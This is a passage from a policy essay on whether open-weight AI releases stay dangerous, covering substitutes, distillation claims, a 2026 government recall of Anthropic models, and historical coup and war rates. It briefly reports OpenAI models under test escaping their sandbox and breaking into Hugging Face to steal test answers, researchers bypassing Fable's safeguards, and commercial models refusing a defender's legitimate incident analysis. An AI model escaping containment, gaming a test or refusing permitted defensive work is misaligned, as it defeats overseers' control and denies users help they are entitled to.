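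Defences have a similarly mixed effect on d. An old model that can exploit a flaw becomes less useful once everyone has fixed it, but attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. According to Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped. Better defences make old weights less dangerous mainly for organisations that install updates promptly. A hospital that still runs unpatched software in 2031 may be just as exposed to a 2026 model as it is now.

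### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

Kimi K3 shows how quickly a substitute can appear and how incomplete it can be. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding. Fable 5 had come out only the month before K3. Axios also reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to twelve months.

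The results on hacking were much weaker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved the most severe result, running code of its own choosing, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

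K3 was therefore close to a full substitute for writing web pages but not for attacking a browser. Commey treats a substitute as something an actor either has or lacks for a given task, so a single value of d for a whole model can mislead. A release might stop adding to someone's coding ability after a month but still add to their hacking ability a year later. The danger should fall only as fast as substitutes for the harmful ability arrive, and general rankings may overstate that rate.

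Access to K3 also depends on equipment. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends hosting it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. A government or large company can arrange that quickly, but a lone scientist probably can't without renting from a host that might notice misuse. The release can therefore become a usable substitute much sooner for some actors than for others.

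American officials said that Moonshot had used distillation as a shortcut, training its model on another model's outputs so that it acquired some of the same abilities. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly distilling Claude on a massive scale. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) quoted the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3.

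*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to the lack of public evidence for the accusation, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The Decoder suggested that K3's poor cyber results fit the accusation. One possible explanation is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a company copying their answers would get few examples of that skill. But a company that built its model independently and spent little effort on hacking could get the same results.

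How much a closed provider can influence λ depends on whether Moonshot needed Fable's outputs. If it did, keeping the weights closed did not let Anthropic prevent partial copying within weeks, but better detection of distillation could slow later substitutes. If it did not, Anthropic could have done little to prevent or delay the substitute. Either explanation supports a high d for general abilities, but not an equally high d for hacking.

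### Actors with and without a substitute

Commey considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, whether built at home, stolen or downloaded from abroad. Its capability is the same whether or not the developer publishes, so it cancels out of the comparison with controlled access:

Advantage of safeguarded open release = (extra benefits + harm that defenders prevent − extra opportunistic misuse) / discount rate − extra irreversibility cost

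The formula does not include the state's intent. Even if the state became hostile the day after the release, the release would be no worse than controlled access with respect to that state. Withholding the weights could even make things worse by denying defenders a tool. When an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's response team first tried commercial models, which refused to process the real attack data. The team finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 that it ran itself.

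This leaves defenders of the benign-intent argument with a dilemma. If a capable state already has a substitute for the release, its friendliness is irrelevant to their case. If the state needs the release to get the capability, it has to stay friendly until it has a substitute.

A release is therefore most dangerous after an intent shift when the actor got its capability from that release. The United States and China can build strong models whatever other developers publish. A friendly government with good laboratories but no advanced AI industry may depend on the release, and so may a militant group with money but few experts. If five of the 20 actors in the earlier example already had lasting substitutes, exposure at d = 0.1 would fall from about 33 to 25 actor-years, and the other 15 actors would account for all of the remaining exposure.

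Substitutes make permanence matter less only if access to them lasts, and an actor can lose that access when its intent changes. An allied government may have access to an equally good closed model from an American company. While it remains an ally, publishing similar weights seems to add little to what it can do. If a coup turns it hostile, the company can close its account, and the downloaded weights then become its only source of the capability. Commey assumes that access to substitutes doesn't depend on such events. An analyst who counts the closed service as a substitute would put the release's marginal risk near zero, but that estimate holds only while the government is friendly.

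A substitute makes the permanence of released weights matter less only if an actor would still have the substitute after turning hostile. Domestic models, stolen weights and other open releases meet this condition, but revocable accounts don't. Relying on other open releases also brings back the problem of collective decisions, since each developer may be justifying its release by pointing to the others.

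Defenders of open release can reply that actors depend on a released model only briefly. With an average lag of six months and a shift rate of 0.02 per year, each actor has only about a 1% chance of turning hostile before an equally capable open model arrives. This reply is good for a developer whose rivals are close behind, but weaker for a model with an unusual dangerous ability that rivals have not matched. Hacking results like K3's suggest that such abilities exist.

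### Improvements after release

Users can increase what a released model can do by training it further, connecting it to better tools or letting it work longer on each task. The case for rapid decay assumes instead that the model stays as it was while everything around it improves. AISI says its tests probably slightly underestimate what open models can do, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from R1 alongside it, which made some of R1's abilities usable on much cheaper equipment.

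Repeated attempts can also help an attacker. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no active defenders, whereas a real company might notice the failures and block later attempts. Still, an attacker with patience or many weakly defended targets could do better than the average score suggests.

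These improvements lower d only when they help the released model more than its substitutes. A new program that lets AI agents plan longer attacks will probably help newer open models at least as much, in which case the old release gains no advantage. But its advantage can grow if the alternatives are closed models, which users can't modify freely, or if someone trains the released weights on rare data about a weapon.

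The effect of later improvements depends on the starting rate, d. If they reduced d by 0.05, exposure from the 20 actors would rise only from 0.14 to 0.15 actor-years at d = 1.7, but from about 33 to 114 at d = 0.1. Later improvements therefore matter little for a model with close rivals, but a modest improvement every year could more than triple the exposure from a model with no near equal.

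## The case that permanent copies protect users when control of access changes

The people who control closed models can change their aims too. A company may drop a product, or its government may decide to cut off foreign users. A customer who relies on closed access assumes that both will stay as well disposed as they are today, which is similar to the assumption about users in premise 3 of the benign-intent argument. A customer with a downloaded copy doesn't need to assume this, because nobody can withdraw the copy, for good reasons or bad.

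On this view, permanence is a benefit as well as a danger, because actors that stay peaceful, probably the majority, keep the model along with any that turn hostile. Whether permanence does more good than harm depends on how often providers and governments cut off harmless users and how much damage the hostile ones could do.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the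 security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to comply immediately and could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners very little that they could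 not get elsewhere.

According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

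Supporters of closed access can point out that this recall worked. Within a day of the government's order, every customer had lost the models. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the government could have made the company delete its own files, but users would have had three days to make copies. Copies of WizardLM-2 survived even though it was online for only a few hours. A general shutdown also stops hostile users whom the provider has not detected, which closing individual accounts can't do. A recall that turns out to be unnecessary can also be reversed, unlike a mistaken release.

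The same events give customers abroad a reason to want a copy. The order used nationality as a crude stand-in for intent, so a hospital in an allied country would have lost access on the same terms as a hostile intelligence service. Anthropic withdrew the models but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people." In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui note that Anthropic's efforts to align with American security policy did not spare it. Customers therefore have to trust the provider's government as well as the provider.

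The episode is better evidence of the government's power than of the damage a withdrawal can do, because few customers can have come to depend on the models in three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. But moving to a rival's newest model might not have helped, since Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Conner calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. Holding accounts with two American companies therefore gives a foreign customer little protection against an American order.

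### The industry letter

Six weeks after the order, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Anthropic did not sign. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. The letter does not mention the June order, but *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reads the letter as a response to fears that the government would restrict open models on safety grounds. Willison finds those fears reasonable after what happened to Fable.

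The signatories argue that customers want assurance that they will not be locked into one provider or lose the capabilities they have built up. A customer with open weights can keep control of its data, adapt the model and run it wherever it likes. The signatories also warn that a few closed models would become "single points of failure" on which everyone depended. Three providers already account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models. Many of the letter's signatories would also gain from wider use of open models, because they sell chips, hosting or software.

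The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks." They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They don't consider this a reason for a ban, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models. The loss of control they list as a risk also protects customers, because a developer that could take its model back from a hostile government could also take it back from a peaceful business.

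The letter discusses current attackers but not users who might become attackers later. Its signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" rather than on an assumption that closed systems are safer. Nobody can demonstrate in advance the harm a currently friendly government would do after a coup, so their standard excludes that risk until it is too late to withdraw the weights.

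### A defence that closed models refused to support

The July attack on Hugging Face supported the signatories' point about defenders. The attacking agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. The company's response team turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to help.

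Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, confirms the refusals and explains that the commercial models' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. With AI's help, the team finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Because the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. Anthropic had tightened Fable's filter about two weeks before, knowing that it would block more harmless requests, but this does not show that the change caused these refusals.

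The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced. The models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI also confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to contain and reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that American models attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model.

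Hugging Face still had access to closed models, but an automatic filter had to infer intent from its request and got it wrong. GLM-5.2 was useful because no provider controlled how the team used it, but an attacker could also have used it to study the same log. Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, so hacking is a hard case for any compromise that removes dangerous abilities from open models.

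Hugging Face does not treat the incident as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack. Closed providers can also prepare by approving defenders in advance. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. If Hugging Face had had that access earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But the provider can withdraw the access whenever its assessment of the customer changes.

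### National models built on foreign weights

Governments have a similar worry about depending on another country. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in an April article that countries increasingly see open models as the most practical way to avoid being locked into one supplier (CNAS, 2026). It argued that sovereignty should mean "continuity under crisis", not control over where the machines are. A downloaded model seems well suited to that purpose, since a government with its own hardware can keep using it even if relations with the country that produced it break down.

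Many governments already depend on open weights. According to the August update of CNAS's Sovereign AI Index, which tracks national AI projects, most of the model projects that disclose what they are built on are modified versions of foreign open models (CNAS, 2026). Three-fifths of these foreign base models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have projects built on models from the French company Mistral, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. If a government had built its national model on a closed American service, an order like the one in June could have stopped that model overnight.

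However, a permanent copy of the weights removes only one kind of dependence, because a government can hold the copy and still lose the means to run it. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that the chips and cloud services beneath a partner country's AI often remain under American control, even in facilities built abroad. CNAS warns that foreign adversaries may target local machines, and that the United Arab Emirates' rules on keeping data in the country limited the use of backups elsewhere.

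Some critics doubt that Chinese open models make a country more independent. The Centre for Future Generations argues that adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another." Lawfare compares them with the Chinese equipment in Ethiopia's telephone network, where the government needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone network needs spare parts and maintenance from its supplier, while a model file keeps working without its developer. It fits better when users need the developer's next version.

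### If publishers stop releasing

Developers who publish weights today can stop, and their governments can make them stop. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 paper, raises the question of what stopping would mean for countries that want AI of their own. The question matters most for Chinese models, which are the strongest open models.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to constraints, including a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese founders estimate that this shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States. If it eased, Beijing would have less reason to encourage publication. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) had already cautioned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the government's support was not guaranteed to continue.

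In July, according to The Wire China (2026), Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a tiered system in which developers could freely publish basic models, the state would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. By 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, considered it unlikely that the country's most powerful models would remain free to download. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected a more closed system since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, and the releases have kept coming.

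On 16 October, China published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. They would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, so it is not a ban on open weights. But it is more lenient toward access that a Chinese company can later cut off than toward some transfers that nobody can reverse. A Chinese official who worried that foreign users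 might become hostile would want the same distinction.

None of this would affect copies that people already have. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* predicts that if Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, products built on the existing ones would keep working but fall behind. The prediction is reasonable, though Sequoia invests in technology companies that may depend on such models. GLM-5.2 was only about a month old when Hugging Face's team needed it, an advantage that a later defender might lack. A model from 2026 may be much less useful against an attacker using one from 2029.

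A halt to new releases would also keep the old copies relevant for longer, since fewer new models would replace them. That would help peaceful users who hold a copy, but it would also prolong the danger from hostile users who hold one.

### Whom permanence protects

Suppose a military junta overthrows an allied government and American AI companies close the country's accounts. The junta loses access, but so do the country's hospitals and the journalists who oppose the junta. If they all have downloaded copies of the model weights, they can keep using the models. The copies help the journalists a great deal, but they also defeat the purpose of cutting off the junta.

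Whom permanent copies protect therefore depends on why access ends. If a provider closes accounts because a user has turned hostile, the copies mainly protect that user. But when access ends because of a trade dispute, a change of company strategy or a government's mistake, they mainly protect people who have done nothing wrong. The June order was closer to the second case because it followed a discovery about the model, not about its foreign users.

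The example of the 20 governments can compare the two effects. Suppose again that each turns hostile at a rate s of 2% a year, and that both the benefit and the added harm of the model decay at a rate d of 10% a year. Under closed access, the provider or its government also permanently cuts off each government that is still friendly at a rate w. For each government, the expected amount of friendly use that a permanent copy saves is:

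1/(s + d) − 1/(s + d + w)

The first term is the friendly use a government gets from a copy that nobody can withdraw, and the second is what it gets from closed access. Both count a year of use at the model's original value. If w is 5% a year, the difference is about 2.5 years for each government, or 49 for all 20. Open weights also add about 33 actor-years of hostile use compared with closed access that ends within three months of a hostile shift. Permanence then does more good than harm only if the harm from a year of hostile use is less than about 1.5 times the benefit from a year of friendly use.

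The numbers are invented, but the exact value of w matters little for a model that could guide a weapons programme. Such a model would almost certainly fail the test, because the harm from one year of hostile use might be thousands of times greater than the benefit from a year of ordinary use.

The test gets harder to pass if withdrawals are temporary. If each one lasted 19 days, as in June, permanent copies would preserve only about 0.4 years of friendly use across all 20 governments. They would then be worthwhile only if a year of hostile use did less than about 1/75 as much harm as a year of friendly use does good. This calculation probably understates what users lose, since a short interruption during a cyberattack can do more damage than its length suggests. Still, it means the case for permanence relies mainly on the fear of long or permanent exclusion, and the June order is not an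 example of that.

### Access that is harder to withdraw

Users may be able to get some of this protection without permanent copies of the most dangerous models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release as a middle way between open and closed. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects countries to combine assured access to foreign models and hardware with a domestic fallback, such as a modified open model, in case someone disrupts that access. It notes that domestic efforts tend to focus on cheaper models suited to local languages and markets. A health ministry could keep essential services running on a modest model that it holds permanently, and use a stronger closed one while it has access. A modest model would not have been enough for Hugging Face, which needed one with considerable security skills.

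Assured access protects users only if whoever assures it can keep the promise. A company's contract could not have protected foreign customers in June, because the company had to obey its government. Using several hosts would not have helped either. Anthropic offers Fable directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it had to restore access on all of them. The assurance would have to come from the government that can order the shutdown, for example through a treaty requiring three months' notice before access ends.

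Such notice would also give hostile users three more months. If a provider took three months to detect a hostile shift and then had to give three months' notice, expected exposure from the 20 governments at d = 0.1 would be about 1.6 actor-years. That is twice the 0.8 for closed access without notice, but far below the 33 for open weights. Peaceful customers would have time to move to another model, but a treaty, unlike a downloaded copy, would not protect them from a government willing to break it.

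## How often capable states turn hostile

People who disagree about releasing model weights mostly disagree about three factual questions: how often the intent of capable actors shifts, how long a release keeps adding harm, and what anyone can do once an actor has turned hostile. Rival models tend to arrive within months, which partly answers how long a single release keeps adding harm. Shifts in intent are easier to study in states than in individuals, because there are few states and political scientists have listed their coups, revolutions and wars for decades. Nobody can list changes of intent directly, so any estimate of how often they happen has to start from events that tend to cause them.

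### Coups, new rulers and wars

A coup can replace a friendly government overnight. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 states over 61 years, 227 of them successful. Assuming roughly 145 independent states in an average year, a state had about a 2.6% chance of a successful coup in any given year.

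The rate varies widely by region and period. Europe had only 12 coup attempts in the whole period, and four succeeded, which is roughly 0.2% per state per year for about 35 states. Successful coups have also become rarer since the 1960s. There were 12 in 1963 and another 12 in 1966, but only 12 in the eight years from 2003 to 2010, or about 0.8% per state per year. Attempts still occur, and Powell and Thyne, who continue to update their list, provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

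The rate also depends on how coups are defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, or 5.8 a year, compared with 3.7 in Powell and Thyne's count. Powell and Thyne leave out invasions, popular uprisings and leaders who seize extra powers, which may explain part of the gap. An analyst of open weights would want to include some of those events, since a revolution can change a government's aims more than a coup does.

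In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza offer a measure that includes revolutions, based on their dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. In 245 of 11,896 country-years, or 2.1%, one leader lost power in breach of the country's rules and another took power in the same way within twelve months. Ordinary changes of leader are far more common. The dataset contains 3,025 spells in office, so about one country in four got a new leader in a typical year.

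Most new leaders come from the same circle as the old ones. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) therefore defines a regime by the rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. On this definition, a dictatorship survives the fall of its dictator about half the time. The 280 autocratic regimes in the data, from 1946 to 2010, had a median life of 14 years, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 5% a year. Monarchies failed at about 2% a year and military regimes at about 13%. More than half of the failures led to another autocracy rather than to democracy.

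Starting a war is a more direct sign of hostile intent. The Correlates of War project lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years, counting only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. If one state started each war and there were about 90 states in an average year, a given state had about a 0.5% chance of starting one each year.

| Event | States and period | Approximate yearly rate per state |
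|---|---|---|
| Successful coup | All states, 1950–2010 | 2.6% |
| Successful coup | European states, 1950–2010 | 0.2% |
| Irregular change of ruler | All states, 1875–2004 | 2.1% |
| Fall of the regime | Monarchies, 1946–2010 | 2% |
| Fall of the regime | Military regimes, 1946–2010 | 13% |
| Starting a war with another state | All states, 1816–2007 | 0.5% |

The illustrative shift rate of 2% is close to the average rate of irregular changes of ruler across all states. But the highest rate in the table is 65 times the lowest, and the states with the highest rates mostly don't have the best laboratories.

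### Rates for capable states

States that can already cause severe harm are more stable than most. Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia (first as the Soviet Union), Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa. By the end of 2025, they had held these weapons for about 500 state-years, counting India and Pakistan from their 1998 tests and using approximate dates for Israel and South Africa.

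There were three clear regime changes in that time: the Soviet collapse in 1991, Pakistan's coup in 1999 and its return to elected government in 2008. That is a rate of 0.6% a year, but with only three events, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.8%. None of them brought a government intent on mass killing to power.

A release matters more to governments that have good laboratories but no equivalent model. Suppose the 20 governments in the earlier example are 12 stable democracies with a yearly regime-change rate of 0.2%, four monarchies with a rate of 2%, and four other autocracies with a rate of 5%. The average rate is about 1.5%. If every regime change produced a hostile government, the last four would account for about 60% of the expected exposure at d = 0.1. A developer worried about future intent should therefore focus most on the least stable governments able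 to use the model, instead of applying one rate to all.

Most regime changes don't produce a government that wants to cause severe harm. If one in four did, which is only a guess, the average shift rate would be about 0.4%. Adding 0.5% for governments that start wars without a regime change brings it to about 0.9%, which would cut the expected exposure from 33 actor-years to about 17. So the illustrative 2% is probably too high for a typical capable state and too low for a military regime. Neither correction is large compared with the uncertainty about how long a release keeps adding harm.

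### New governments with old aims

The weakest part of this estimate is the link between changes of regime and changes of intent. Pakistan shows that a government can fall without its aims changing. Khan's *Pakistan Political Transitions and Nuclear Management* describes how control of the country's nuclear programme passed from the president to the army chief in 1993, after the president and prime minister were both forced to resign. General Pervez Musharraf seized power in October 1999, about a year and a half after Pakistan demonstrated its nuclear weapons. But Khan finds a strong consensus across Pakistani politics about what the weapons are for. A dataset of coups would include the 1999 coup, although it seems to have changed little about Pakistan's nuclear intentions.

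A government's aims can also change while its leader stays in office. Vladimir Putin had led Russia for 22 years, as president or prime minister, when he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The change did not follow a coup, election or revolution, so the datasets on changes of power would not have recorded it.

A failing dictatorship may become dangerous before the regime changes. Geddes and colleagues cite research finding that dictators who expect punishment after losing power are more likely to start wars. Many have good reason to expect it, since 69% of leaders in regimes built around one man faced exile, prison or death after their fall, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party. A friendly dictator facing a revolt might attack a neighbour to rally support, and an analyst who waited for him to fall would then notice the shift too late.

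Even an orderly change of leader can weaken a government's earlier assurances. Goemans and colleagues studied 122 international crises between pairs of states that had clashed before. Leaders who reopened a dispute after being involved in the previous crisis were much less likely to refuse to make any concession if there had been an earlier settlement (41% refused, against 72% without one). When a new leader reopened the dispute, the figures were 43% and 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 47 crises involved new leaders, so the study may have missed a real effect. Still, a developer that relies on a government's promise not to misuse a model may be relying on the promise of one leader, who may leave office within a few years.

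Intent can also differ within a single state. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects four cases in which political turmoil threatened a government's control of its nuclear arsenal. In April 1961, generals attempted a coup in Algiers while French forces had a nuclear device at a test site in Algeria, and the device became "the object of competing loyalties." During the Cultural Revolution, rival factions split China's main nuclear research centre, and a regional party boss is believed to have indirectly threatened to seize the country's nuclear test site. The other two cases are the Soviet collapse and Pakistan's repeated crises.

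None of these governments lost a weapon, partly because a weapon is a physical object that soldiers can guard, move or, as the French did in 1961, detonate. A file is harder to keep from a rebel faction. If the weights are already public, the faction can download them even if the government guards its own copy.

### What Iran's new rulers inherited

Iran went from American ally to enemy in less than a year. The Shah left the country in January 1979. Within weeks, according to the Center for Systemic Peace, militants loyal to Ayatollah Khomeini had defeated the monarchists and the security forces of a caretaker government. Geddes and colleagues use Iran to illustrate a complete change of regime, because the new rulers arrested most of the powerful people who had not fled and replaced them with clergy and Revolutionary Guard leaders. Yet Iran only moved from −10 to −6 on Polity, a widely used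 scale of democracy, so such a scale may be a poor measure of a government's intent towards other countries.

Iran's new government inherited one of the best-equipped air forces in the region. The United States had delivered 79 F-14 fighters, then among the most advanced in the world, and more than 200 F-4 Phantoms. It had also supplied a small research reactor, which started up in 1967, and highly enriched uranium to fuel it. The United States could stop future deliveries, and Iran never received the 160 F-16 fighters the Shah had ordered, but the United States could not take back what had already arrived.

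Iranian pilots flew the F-14s throughout the war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Iraq had started the war, so Iran's new government used its American aircraft largely for defence. Although that government had turned hostile to the United States, it did not use the aircraft mainly against the country that had supplied them.

The aircraft were hard to keep flying after the United States stopped supplying parts and technical help. Iranian crews stripped some aircraft to repair others, and buyers looked for parts on the black market. The Reagan administration itself broke the embargo in 1985 and 1986 by secretly selling Iran missiles and parts for American-made air defences, which led to the Iran-Contra affair. After the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had many of them shredded so that their parts could not reach Iran. Iran still had some F-14s in June 2025, when Israel said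 it had destroyed several on the ground.

The reactor depended on imported fuel, which the United States stopped supplying after the revolution. Iran turned to Argentina, which agreed in 1987 to convert the reactor to a less enriched fuel and delivered that fuel in 1993. In 2010, as the supply ran low, Iran began enriching its own uranium to nearly 20%, saying the reactor needed it. The American cutoff limited Iran's use of the reactor for decades, but it also gave the government a justification for acquiring a more dangerous capability.

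A government that inherited a copy of an AI model could keep it working without the developer. It would still need electricity and chips, which eventually fail, but many kinds of computer can run the same model, whereas the F-14 had one manufacturer and a small stock of parts. Export controls on chips might slow the new government down, especially if it wanted to run a very large model for many users, but they would do less to stop it from running a model on hardware it already had.

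A revolution can also drive away the people who know how to use advanced equipment. Iran's new rulers jailed many of the air force's officers, then released some of the pilots when Iraq invaded. A new government with a capable model might depend less on experts who had fled, because the model could supply some of their knowledge. The inherited weights could then be most useful when the revolution had most damaged the state's other capabilities.

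### Iraq's suppliers in the 1980s

Iraq had the same leader before and after the West came to see it as an enemy. Saddam Hussein became president in 1979 and invaded Iran the next year. Many Western governments feared an Iranian victory, so they tolerated or encouraged trade with Iraq. France sold it Mirage F1 fighters and anti-ship missiles. West German companies helped equip the plants where Iraq made chemical weapons. The American government licensed exports with civilian and military uses, including samples of disease-causing bacteria from an American collection.

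Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and several countries that had sold weapons to Iraq joined the coalition against it. France at first kept its Mirage F1s out of the 1991 air war because allied pilots might have mistaken them for the ones it had sold to Iraq.

By 1984, Iraq's suppliers had seen it invade a neighbour and use chemical weapons. Its target changed in 1990, and calling that a change of intent would be too generous to the suppliers. An intent distribution that sorts governments into "benign" and "hostile" can hide this difference, because a government may be willing to cause severe harm to one country and still be useful to another. The question for a developer is whether the government would use the model to cause severe harm to anyone, and Iraq would have failed that test before most of the sales.

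### South Africa's retreat from nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons itself and then dismantled them. It had six complete bombs and part of a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ended the programme, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He disclosed the programme's existence in March 1993, a year before the election that ended white rule.

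The threat that South Africa's nuclear weapons were meant to deter had receded, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Soviet influence in the region was fading. De Klerk's government wanted to end the country's isolation, and some observers suspect it also did not want the African National Congress to inherit the bombs. If so, it was judging how dangerous the bombs were by the intentions it expected a future government to have.

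The South African case counts against treating every change in intent as a danger, and shows that a capability can disappear before power changes hands. De Klerk could have bombs dismantled, and international inspectors could then compare the country's records of how much enriched uranium it had made with what remained. A government that wanted to give up a downloaded model could delete its copies, but no inspector could confirm that none was left, and a later government could download the model again.

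### The Soviet programme that outsiders misjudged

An observer can also mistake old hostility for new. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975, but kept developing them in secret. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, write that its programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. American intelligence still grossly underestimated the programme as the Cold War ended. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

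Western assessments of the Soviet biological weapons programme changed around 1990 because the truth came out, which could be mistaken for the Soviet Union becoming more hostile. If Soviet intent changed at all in those years, it probably became less hostile, since Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and said it had ended. The US government now says that Russia has an offensive programme. It is hard to tell from outside whether Russia stopped and started again or never stopped.

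Misreading a government's present intent can leave out more exposure than overlooking a future shift. In the exposure formula with d = 0.1 and s = 0.02, a government that is benign on release day adds about 1.7 actor-years, while one that is secretly hostile from the start adds 10. A developer that wrongly classifies one government out of 20 as harmless therefore misses about as much exposure as six benign governments add. This is a problem for the benign-intent argument even if no government's intent ever changes.

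Cross and Carus note that the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons during the Second World War, while Western authorities seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's. Biological weapons research looks much like ordinary civilian science, and most past programmes had fewer than 100 staff.

### Why states start and stop weapons programmes

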